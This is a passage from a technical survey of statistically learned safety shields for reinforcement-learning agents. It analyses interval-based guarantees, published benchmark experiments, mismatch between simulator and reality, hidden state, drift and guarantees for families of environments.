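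Roderick and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and acts nearly as well as the best safe policy in all but a limited number of steps. The algorithm stops updating a state-action pair's statistics after m samples, which fixes the maximum number of updates in advance. This proof also uses a union bound over updates, dividing δ by both m and the number of pairs so that every sample count at which an interval might be used gets an equal share.

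The assumptions are strong, because the designers must know a valid p_min and must supply, for every step of the way back from a new pair, an analogue inside the safe set at a distance of at most p_min/4. Two pairs that close must have the same possible transitions, since a transition possible in only one of them would make them differ by at least p_min. The method also aims for no violations at all, so it could never let the robot use either bridge, since both carry some risk of a fall.

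In the experiments, an agent jumped between islands in a grid world or between platforms in a simple game. Three standard learning methods without safety restrictions reached, on average, 85, 915 and 5,016 unsafe states in the grid world, and 83, 768 and 542 in the game. The agents restricted to the known safe set reached none. Of the restricted agents, the one using the full algorithm took far fewer poor steps before settling on a good policy.

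A shield with a limit above zero could use analogies too. Suppose the designers build a copy of the narrow bridge over dry ground and have engineering reasons to believe its fall probability is within 0.01 of the real one. If the robot falls 50 times in a planned series of 1,000 practice crossings, the Clopper-Pearson upper end is about 0.07. Adding 0.01 for the difference between the bridges gives 0.08, and the shield can allow the real bridge before the robot has ever tried it. As with p_min, δ does not cover the chance that the 0.01 is wrong.

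## Measured violations and rewards for shields built from fixed samples

Experiments with fixed samples are easier to judge than those in which the agent gathers its own data, because the designers compute the intervals once and the shield stays the same throughout training. Two papers report such experiments. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues drew samples from simulators and compared interval-based shields with point-estimate shields. Galesloot and colleagues used logs of past runs and compared learning with and without a shield.

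### Interval-based and point-estimate shields on six benchmarks

For each benchmark, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built four shields. A reference shield applied the method that Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall had developed for known models to the true transition probabilities. The point-estimate shield applied the same method to observed frequencies. The other two were budget shields on interval models with δ = 0.05, one for designers who know the transition graph and one for designers who know only the minimum transition probability p_min. The three learned shields used between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair.

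The six benchmarks consist of three tasks with two versions each. In Media Streaming, the agent fills a data buffer at a slow or a fast rate and loses a point whenever the buffer is empty. The standard version limits the agent to 50 uses of the fast rate. The alternative version is the data-buffer benchmark from earlier sections, in which a danger level moves at random and must not exceed 20. At each step, this level rises with probability 0.8 if the agent uses the fast rate and 0.4 if it uses the slow rate.

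In Colour Bomb, a robot on a 15-by-15 grid earns a point for each coloured region it reaches, and one move in ten goes wrong. The standard version forbids bomb cells. The temporal-logic version lets the robot enter them, but it must then reach a medic cell within ten steps and also be in one a step later. In Pac-Man, the agent collects coins while a ghost moves towards it 40% of the time. In the slippery version, Pac-Man's moves also go wrong one time in ten.

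| Benchmark | States | Violation limit p | Clean runs needed to support p at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming, standard | 1,040 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Media Streaming, alternative | 2,222 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Colour Bomb, standard | 225 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Colour Bomb, temporal logic | 4,950 | 0.01 | 299 |
| Pac-Man | 4,624 | 0.05 | 59 |
| Pac-Man, slippery | 4,624 | 0.5 | 5 |

Four of the six limits allow a violation in half of all runs, far more than most real applications would accept. The standard version of Media Streaming also cannot show any advantage of intervals when the graph is known, because its safety depends only on how often the agent chooses the fast rate. No transition probability affects the risk, so a point-estimate shield is exactly right even after ten samples.

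Both interval-based shields met the required safety rate in every measurement where there was enough data to build them. At small sample sizes, their safety rates were well above the requirement, and the agents earned less reward. With more samples, rewards rose nearly to the level reached under the reference shield. Agents with point-estimate shields often earned high rewards even with few samples, as in Pac-Man, but frequently missed the required safety rate at small and moderate sample sizes.

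The width of the intervals explains the pattern. Suppose a robot in the standard Colour Bomb grid, which has about 5,600 possible transitions, is next to a bomb and has tried a move ten times without slipping onto the bomb. The Clopper-Pearson upper end for that slip is then about 0.71, so the shield treats the move as extremely dangerous. The true probability is 0.025, and after 20,000 samples the upper end is typically about 0.030. After the same ten moves, the point-estimate shield treats the slip as impossible, which gives the robot more freedom and more reward but no protection.

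Samples were sometimes too small for any interval-based shield, as in slippery Pac-Man. When the graph is unknown, designers also need enough samples to rule out unseen transitions. In an open cell of the Colour Bomb grid, with p_min = 0.025, the test that adds up the lower ends would require about 35,000 samples per pair. Yet Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report a workable sample size for the unknown-graph shield in each environment, and they never drew more than 20,000. Their program may therefore rule out unseen transitions one at a time, which requires only about 640 samples in that cell.

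### What 15 evaluation runs can establish

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured safety as the share of 15 evaluation runs that met the specification, averaged over three repetitions with different random seeds. If none of 15 runs ends in a violation, the true violation probability could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence, because 0.82¹⁵ is about 0.05. Fifteen runs are therefore enough to check a limit of 0.5, but not the two stricter limits.

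In the temporal-logic version of Colour Bomb, a shield with a violation probability of 0.05, five times the limit, would complete 15 runs without a violation 46% of the time. The test can also make a shield that meets its limit appear to fail. In ordinary Pac-Man, the required safety rate is 95%, and one violation in 15 runs gives a measured rate of 93.3%. A shield whose violation probability is exactly 0.05 would have at least one violation in 54% of such tests. Three violations in 15 runs would be reasonable evidence that the shield exceeded the limit.

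Pooling the three seeds gives 45 runs. If none of them has a violation, the average violation probability of the three policies is below about 6.4% at the same confidence. The summary graphs also average the measurements over the course of training, which adds more runs. The policy changes during training, so a dangerous early policy may not be visible in the average. The averages are still a valid check because the limit applies to every policy that the shield allows.

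Adding more runs only retests the same shields, and three seeds provide at most three data sets for each setting. Even if 30% of data sets led to unsafe shields, which is six times the error allowance δ, all three shields would be safe about a third of the time. The experiments give good evidence that intervals make shields more cautious and that point estimates are unreliable with little data, but almost no evidence about the value of δ.

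### Learning from logs with and without a shield

Galesloot and colleagues used many more data sets. Their experiments concern safe policy improvement, in which a program must use a log of past runs to find a policy that, with high probability, is not much worse than the baseline, the policy that produced the log.

Galesloot and colleagues tested two existing methods. SPIBB changes the baseline's behaviour only for state-action pairs that occur often enough in the log, which in these experiments meant more than three or seven times. For rarer pairs, it keeps the baseline's probabilities. DUIPI estimates the uncertainty in each action's value and subtracts a penalty for it. To add a shield, they removed the blocked actions from the baseline, divided their probability equally among the allowed ones, and let the learning method choose only allowed actions.

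In each of 1,000 repetitions, the experimenters collected a new log from the baseline policy, used each learning method to produce a policy from it, and evaluated these policies in the true environment. They reported the average performance and the average of the ten worst results. The error allowance was δ = 0.1.

The benchmarks were Wet Chicken, in which a boat drifts towards a waterfall; Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes; a version of Pac-Man with two ghosts; and randomly generated MDPs with traps.

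| Benchmark | States | Threshold θ | Random part of the baseline | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 50 | 0.2 | 50% | Better than without, but average slightly below zero with little data |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | 0.2 | 95% | Average stayed above zero |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | 0.2 | 50% | Almost no policies with negative performance |
| Pac-Man | 117,649 | 0.01 | 50% | Worst 1% better than the average without a shield |

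Shielding helped most when the logs were small, and it improved the worst results more than the average. The Pac-Man result is the most striking because it held for every log size in the largest of the four models. With enough data, the methods performed similarly with and without a shield, so the shield did not prevent near-optimal policies. Some averages of the worst ten results lay so far below the rest that Galesloot and colleagues cut off their main graphs at −60 for Wet Chicken, −5 for Frozen Lake and −4 for the random MDPs.

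Part of the improvement comes from the choice of baseline. At least half of the baseline's behaviour was random, so just deleting its most dangerous actions would help. Both learning methods depend on the baseline when data are scarce, so they benefit from a safer one. The results show that a shield is better than none in these settings, but Galesloot and colleagues did not test a point-estimate shield, so the results do not show that the intervals are responsible for the improvement.

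In some benchmarks, the shielded baseline got worse as the log grew. Galesloot and colleagues chose thresholds that suited small logs and kept them for all log sizes. With more data, the intervals narrow and the worst-case risks fall, so more actions pass the fixed threshold, including some that the random part of the baseline uses badly. A designer who tunes θ on a small log can therefore expect the shield to become less protective as data is added, even though the guarantee for each action stays the same.

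The formal guarantee probably contributed little to the Pac-Man result. To pass the threshold of 0.01, an action that might lead straight into a ghost needs an interval with a half-width below 0.01. With Hoeffding's formula, this takes about 15,000 samples of that state-action pair even if its interval gets all of δ, and more than 80,000 if δ is split equally among all transitions. No realistic log contains that many samples for each of hundreds of thousands of pairs, so the shield must have used its fallback rule in most dangerous situations. Similarly, in Brorholt and colleagues' own experiments, the shield with Hoeffding intervals sometimes never became precise enough to stop relying on the fallback. Worst-case risks are evidently useful for ranking actions long before they are low enough to certify any of them.

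### Reward as a substitute for the violation probability

Galesloot and colleagues inferred safety mainly from reward. In their benchmarks, only unsafe states have a negative reward, so a policy with negative performance must sometimes reach an unsafe state. However, a policy that sometimes reaches an unsafe state can still have positive performance. For example, if reaching the goal in Frozen Lake earns one point and falling into a hole loses one point, a policy that reaches the goal in 60% of runs and falls into a hole in the other 40% earns 0.2 points on average before discounting, although its risk is twice the threshold.

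Reward and the specification also define failure differently. With small logs in Frozen Lake, the shielded methods often settled on policies that avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. These policies earned close to zero reward, and Galesloot and colleagues describe them as safe. But the specification requires the agent to reach the goal, so every run that never reaches it is a violation. A threshold shield can permit this because it only checks that the agent could still succeed from the current state. In Wet Chicken, the boat satisfies the specification as soon as it reaches the edge of the waterfall. If it then goes over, it loses a large amount of reward without violating the specification.

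The average of the worst ten results is closer to a test of δ because each result comes from a different log. But with δ = 0.1, the guarantee allows up to 100 of 1,000 logs to produce a model that excludes the true probabilities, and all ten of the worst policies could come from those logs.

Galesloot and colleagues do not report how many of their interval models contained the true probabilities. They could have counted them, because they knew the true environment and generated 1,000 logs for each setting. The count would have measured the failure rate directly, to within about two percentage points. It would have been particularly useful because Hoeffding's inequality does not justify their intervals, which are centred on smoothed estimates.

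### An experiment that would test both p and δ

A full test requires an environment with known probabilities, many independent data sets and an exact calculation for every shield. For each data set, the experimenters would

1. draw the samples, compute the intervals and build the shield,
2. check whether every interval contains its true probability, and
3. calculate the highest violation probability that any allowed policy has in the true environment.

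The violation probability should exceed p for at most a fraction δ of the data sets. If it exceeds p even once when all the intervals are correct, there is a mistake in the proof or the program. If an interval misses the true transition probability but the violation probability stays within p, the error was harmless. The experimenters should also report how often the method returned no shield, because a method that never returns one passes the test trivially.

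The guarantee covers even the most dangerous policy the shield allows, so the calculation must cover it too. A trained agent may never take the unsafe actions that a faulty shield allows, for example because there are no coins near the ghost. For a threshold shield, ordinary value iteration finds the most dangerous policy by picking the riskiest allowed action in each state. For a budget shield, the calculation must also track the remaining budget, which can be approximated well with a fine grid of budget values.

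Sampled runs are a poor replacement for this calculation. To distinguish a violation probability of 0.05 from one of 0.06 with a 5% chance of error either way, the experimenters would need about 5,600 runs for each shield. Even then, the test would wrongly reject up to 5% of the shields that just meet the limit, and these false rejections alone could match the 5% failure rate that δ = 0.05 allows.

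With 1,000 data sets and δ = 0.05, the guarantee allows 50 unsafe shields on average. If the experimenters found 38 or fewer, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.05. If they found 63 or more, they would have good evidence that the rate is above 0.05. If they found a number in between, they would need more data sets.

The choice of environment matters as much as the number of data sets. If the true risks are far from the limit, even badly wrong intervals rarely lead to an unsafe shield. A demanding test sets the true risks just above the limit. Suppose both bridges have a fall probability of 0.101, the limit is p = 0.10, and the robot tries each bridge 220 times. A point-estimate shield would then wrongly allow at least one bridge for nearly 80% of data sets. With Clopper-Pearson intervals and τ = 0.0125, a shield makes this mistake for at most 1.25% of data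 sets, because only an upper end that is too low can cause it. That is a quarter of the allowance, and in larger models the union bound may make the error rate an even smaller fraction of it. The excess risk in this example is only 0.001, so experimenters should report how far each shield exceeds the limit as well as how many shields exceed it.

The experiment would take little computation. It requires no agent training, and anyone who knows the true probabilities can draw all the outcomes for a state-action pair at once, as a single set of counts. For the alternative version of Media Streaming, this means 4,444 such draws per data set instead of 89 million simulated steps. The three tasks of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues are also available in MASA, the software library they built their code on.

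No published study appears to have run this experiment. Brorholt and colleagues came closest. They repeated their training many times and calculated each final policy's violation probability exactly, but they report only the averages. An average of 4.5% could mean that every policy had a 4.5% risk, or that one policy in ten had a 45% risk and the rest had none. Their data also came from the agent's own runs, and their default intervals have no guarantee to test. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) instead estimates the error rates of an agent's perception and builds a shield from Clopper-Pearson intervals on those rates. Its experiments compare the safety and usability of several shields and measure how cautious its approximation is, but they were not designed to measure how often a new data set would produce intervals that miss the true error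 rates.

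## Whether the bound carries over to the real environment

Premise 7 of the guarantee requires that the deployed environment be an MDP over the states the designers chose, with fixed probabilities, and that the samples come from that same environment. Work on learned shields usually assumes both. Brorholt and colleagues explicitly assume a static environment, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues draw their samples from a simulator of the same MDP in which they later test the agent. The premise therefore holds by construction in their experiments, which give no evidence about how often it holds elsewhere.

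If a simulator's transition probabilities differ from the real ones, more simulated data can make the shield less safe. Suppose the narrow bridge has a fall probability of 0.05 in the simulator and 0.12 in reality, and the limit is p = 0.10. After 100 simulated crossings with five falls, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.012 to 0.132, and the shield blocks the bridge because the upper end is above the limit. After 220 simulated crossings with 11 falls, the upper end is just below 0.10, so the shield lets the robot onto a bridge whose real fall probability exceeds the limit. Both intervals contain the simulator's probability, but the second is too narrow to include the real one as well.

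### How much a mismatch adds to the risk

Let ρ be the largest total variation distance between a real transition distribution and the corresponding sampled one. This distance is the amount of probability that must move between next states to turn one distribution into the other. For a crossing with two outcomes, it is the difference between the two fall probabilities.

By the side-by-side argument used earlier for sampling error, runs of the same policy in the two environments are still together after H steps with probability at least (1 − ρ)ᴴ. A violation in the real environment requires either a violation in the sampled one or a separation. If the intervals contain the sampled probabilities, every policy that the shield allows therefore satisfies

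real risk ≤ p + 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴴ ≤ p + Hρ.

With H = 100 and ρ = 0.001, the last term is 0.10, or 0.095 in the exact form. A shield with p = 0.10 then guarantees only a bound of about 0.195. The last term does not depend on the number of samples, so more sampling cannot reduce it.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove that the exact form cannot be improved without further assumptions. For example, if the simulated robot never falls in a corridor of 100 steps and the real one falls with probability 0.001 at each step, the real risk of a fall is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095.

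The product Hρ is a good approximation only while it is small. Over 2,000 steps it would be 2, which is useless as a bound on a probability, while the exact form gives 0.865. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) attributes this difference to how the error is measured. Adding up distances lets the error grow without limit, but tracking the overlap between the two distributions keeps it below 1.

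Neither form helps if runs have no time limit, because even a tiny risk at every step then makes it certain that a violation will eventually occur. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) studies such comparisons for unlimited runs, where nearly identical transition probabilities can still lead to very different risks.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the same inequality for a shield that replaces a risky action with one from a backup policy. When the shield has to learn the model, it uses point estimates and looks H steps ahead. Every estimated distribution must then be within ε′/H of the true one, where ε′ is at most the risk allowed at that step. Suppose a 100-step run has a total risk limit of 0.10, split evenly across the steps, and the shield looks 100 steps ahead. Each step may carry a risk of 0.001, so the estimates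 must be correct to within 0.00001. Under Theorem 2, the required number of visits to each state-action pair grows with (H/ε′)², which is 10¹⁰ here, before a further factor for the number of states.

Those visits bring the estimates close to the environment the agent visited, which may differ from the one where it will be used. For tasks such as the video game Seaquest, a neural network learns the dynamics, and Goodall and Belardinelli assume that it is suitably accurate. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also derives its guarantee from a limit on the error per step. Both guarantees are conditional on a value of ρ that someone has to justify separately.

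### Widening the intervals

If the designers have a value for ρ, they can restore the original limit by widening every interval by ρ at each end. No single probability can differ between the two environments by more than the total variation distance, so whenever the original intervals contain the sampled probabilities, the widened ones contain the real ones. A shield computed from the widened intervals therefore keeps the real risk at or below p with the same error allowance δ. The practice bridge over dry ground was an example of this, with ρ = 0.01. The widened model must also include every transition that the real environment might have but the simulator lacks, with an interval from 0 to ρ.

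With three or more outcomes, this is more cautious than necessary, because the adversary can raise several dangerous probabilities by ρ each. A tighter model contains only distributions within ρ of some distribution that the original intervals allow. The budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can use such a model, because their soundness proof is not restricted to intervals.

Allowing for mismatch can make a shield much less permissive. In the earlier corridor of 100 steps, the fall probability is 0.0005 per step, the true risk is 0.049 and the limit is 0.10. The error at each step can be at most 0.000553, and this margin now has to cover both sampling error and mismatch. With ρ = 0.001, the upper end for each step is at least 0.0015 even with unlimited data. The worst-case risk is then at least 0.139, so no shield exists. With ρ = 0.0002, a shield is possible, but the sampling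 error can be at most 0.000353. By Bernstein's inequality with the true variance, this raises the number of samples needed per step from about 40,000 to about 89,000.

A simpler remedy is to keep the intervals as they are and lower the limit from p to p − Hρ. This allows for a mismatch at every step, whereas widening the intervals has an effect only where a shift in probability raises the risk. If every run passes the river in exactly five of its 100 steps and cannot end in the water anywhere else, allowing for a mismatch of 0.001 takes about 0.005 off the allowed risk with wider intervals and 0.10 with the lower limit.

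### A floor that is sometimes wet

So far, we have assumed that the real environment is an MDP with slightly different transition probabilities. It may also depend on something that the designers left out of the state. The following example is a calculation, not an experiment.

A robot crosses a hall three times in each run, and a run counts as a violation if the robot slips at least twice. In 10% of runs the floor is wet throughout, and the robot slips with probability 0.30 on each crossing. In the other runs the floor is dry and the probability is 0.02. The model does not record whether the floor is wet, so the designers estimate the average slip probability, 0.1 · 0.30 + 0.9 · 0.02 = 0.048. From this, the model predicts a violation probability of

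3 · 0.048² · 0.952 + 0.048³ ≈ 0.0067.

In reality, the violation probability is 0.216 on a wet floor and about 0.0012 on a dry one, which gives

0.1 · 0.216 + 0.9 · 0.0012 ≈ 0.0227.

With a limit of 0.01, the shield would allow all three crossings, although the real risk is more than twice the limit.

The prediction fails because each slip is evidence about the floor. After a slip on the first crossing, the probability that the floor is wet rises from 0.10 to 0.03/0.048, or 0.625. The probability of a slip on the next crossing is then 0.195, up from 0.048 on the first. Because the slip probability depends on earlier crossings, the environment is not an MDP over the designers' states. Suilen and colleagues rely on the Markov property to split each recorded run into independent experiments, which is invalid here because all three crossings are on the same floor.

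A hidden state can make the model too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. If a single slip counted as a violation, the model would predict a risk of 0.137, while the real risk would be 0.119. Slips are concentrated in the wet runs, so more runs have several slips, and fewer have any, than the model predicts.

Whether the designers can notice the problem depends on how they sample. If a simulator draws a new floor for every crossing, the slips are independent with probability 0.048, and no statistical test on those samples will reveal the problem. Records of whole runs can reveal it. In 1,000 runs, the robot slips on the first crossing about 48 times and slips again on the second in about nine of those cases, while the model predicts about two.

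The most direct fix is to add a sensor for water and a separate state for a wet floor. Without a sensor, the designers can use whole runs to estimate a separate slip probability for each combination of crossing number and number of earlier slips. In this example, the rest of the past adds no information about the floor, so the model then gives the correct risk of 0.0227. This method requires estimating more probabilities, whereas adding a slip counter to an ordinary MDP creates no new unknown probabilities.

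The guarantee also holds with wider intervals, because the proof for the budget shield allows the adversary to react to the whole history. An upper end of 0.195 covers every situation the robot can face before a violation. The worst-case risk is then 0.099, more than four times the real risk, so a limit of 0.05 could not be guaranteed even though the floor meets it. The general bound is looser still. After a slip, the real probability exceeds the modelled one by 0.147, so Hρ is 0.44, while the risk rises by only 0.016.

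*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) takes another approach, in which the agent infers unknown parameters of the environment while it acts. The state of the shielded environment includes the history, the current parameter values and a remaining safety budget, and the agent chooses an inference action along with each control action. A robot with this shield could become more cautious after its first slip, but only if its designers knew that floors can be wet and modeled how wetness affects safety.

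### Drift, simulator error and wrong labels

An environment drifts if it changes during or after sampling. PAC guarantees can still be meaningful under drift if the designers know a limit on its speed, so Suilen and colleagues go too far in considering them meaningless. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples but not identical probabilities. If the probabilities vary, it limits the distance between the observed frequency and the average probability during sampling.

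Suppose the narrow bridge's fall probability changes by at most d per crossing. The average over the last N crossings then differs from the current value by at most about Nd/2, so a valid half-width is

√( ln(2/τ) / (2N) ) + Nd/2.

The first term falls with N and the second rises, so beyond some point, including older data widens the interval. With τ = 0.0125 and d = 0.000001, the half-width is smallest, at about 0.020, when the estimate uses roughly the last 13,600 crossings. The designers also have to add the drift expected before the next update. This calculation does not cover a sudden change such as a flood, for which no useful d exists.

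Simulated samples cannot be used to estimate ρ, because they carry no information about the simulator's error. Real trials can, but many are needed. If the simulated robot never falls at some step, it takes 5,073 real trials without a fall to show that the real fall probability is below 0.001 at τ = 0.0125. Those trials alone would give the designers the same interval, so using the simulator would not reduce the number of real trials needed. It would do so only if an engineering argument limited the simulator's error.

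Designers with a finished policy can skip ρ and test the policy on whole runs in the real environment. The 29 clean runs calculated earlier for p = 0.10 are enough even if the environment has hidden states, as long as the runs are independent and conditions do not change afterwards.

There is little evidence on the transfer from simulation to reality. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) describe a shield that uses safe simulated predictions to choose among safe actions. They report that it is robust to shifts between simulation and reality without further training, but their experiments use gridworlds and so provide no value of ρ for a physical system.

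Wrong safety labels can be worse than wrong probabilities. Bian and Abate's bound depends on comparing only states with equal labels. If the designers label thin ice as safe ground, the agent may walk onto it in every run even if every transition probability is correct (ρ = 0). The real risk is at most p plus the probability of visiting a mislabelled state, and the shield does not limit that probability.

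Occasional labelling errors are easier to handle than permanent ones. If a cell marked as safe is dangerous on at most a fraction λ of visits, regardless of what happened earlier, the error acts like a mismatch of λ per step and adds at most Hλ to the bound. For permanent errors, the only remedy within the model is to mark every state whose label is in doubt as unsafe, which again blocks more actions.

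### Guarantees for a family of environments

When conditions vary between deployments, designers can treat the environment as random. They sample several environments and seek a guarantee for a new one drawn from the same distribution.

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (*Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, 2023) assume that the sampled environments are fully known. They train one policy for the worst of 200 samples and apply a result from scenario optimisation, which derives guarantees for new cases from a finite number of sampled constraints. With a confidence of 0.99999, this result bounds the probability that the policy's success probability in a new environment falls below the stated level. They compare this approach with merging all the samples into an interval MDP and with computing a separate policy for each environment. The table gives the results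 for one version of a drone model.

| Method | Stated success probability | Bound on the share of new environments below it | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged interval MDP | 0.065 | 1 | 0.015 |
| One policy for all samples | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.077 |
| Separate policy for each environment | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.003 if the conditions are known, 0.749 if not |

The merged model does badly because its adversary again chooses each transition separately. Rickard and colleagues point out that wind may push the drone left or right into an obstacle but is unlikely to do both. A bound of 1 provides no guarantee, even though the policy rarely fell below its stated level in tests. Separate policies do best in theory, but using them requires knowing the true conditions at run time.

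Schnitzer and colleagues extend the guarantee to sampled environments that are themselves unknown. In their drone example, they tested a policy on 300 environments, with up to a million recorded runs in each. The stated success probability was 0.710, just below the true worst value of 0.711 among the samples. With 99% confidence, the policy's success probability falls below 0.710 in at most 2.7% of new environments, and the measured share was 0.3%. If the 300 success probabilities had been known exactly, the bound would have been about 1.5%, from solving (1 − ε)³⁰⁰ = 0.01. The rest of the 2.7% accounts for the possibility that some of the estimated interval models are wrong.

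This guarantee differs from that of a shield with a fixed p. Suppose the hall floor stays wet or dry for a whole day instead of a single run. The average violation probability is still 0.0227, but on a wet day about one run in five ends in a violation. About 30 of 300 sampled days would be wet, so the highest violation probability in the sample would be 0.216. The certificate would guarantee a violation probability of at most 0.216 on at least 97.3% of days. To certify the dry-day value of 0.0012, the designers would have to discard all the wet days, and the bound on the share of days that exceed this value would then have to be above 10%.

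Accounting for rare conditions requires many sampled environments. To limit the exceptions to one in a thousand with 99% confidence, the designers would need about 4,600 environments, even if they could measure the risk in each one exactly. More runs in the same 300 environments would not help.

Both papers certify a single policy. The argument would also work for a shield, although neither paper applies it to one. The designers would first build the shield, then sample a fresh set of environments and compute the highest risk of any policy the shield allows in each. The largest of these values would replace the worst performance in the argument.

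The certificate still requires a weaker form of premise 7, that new environments come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. If drone tests take place only in summer, the certificate does not cover winter winds. However, the effect of such a mismatch does not grow with the length of a run, because the environment is drawn only once. If the two distributions differ by 0.001 in total variation, the share of exceptions rises by at most 0.001.
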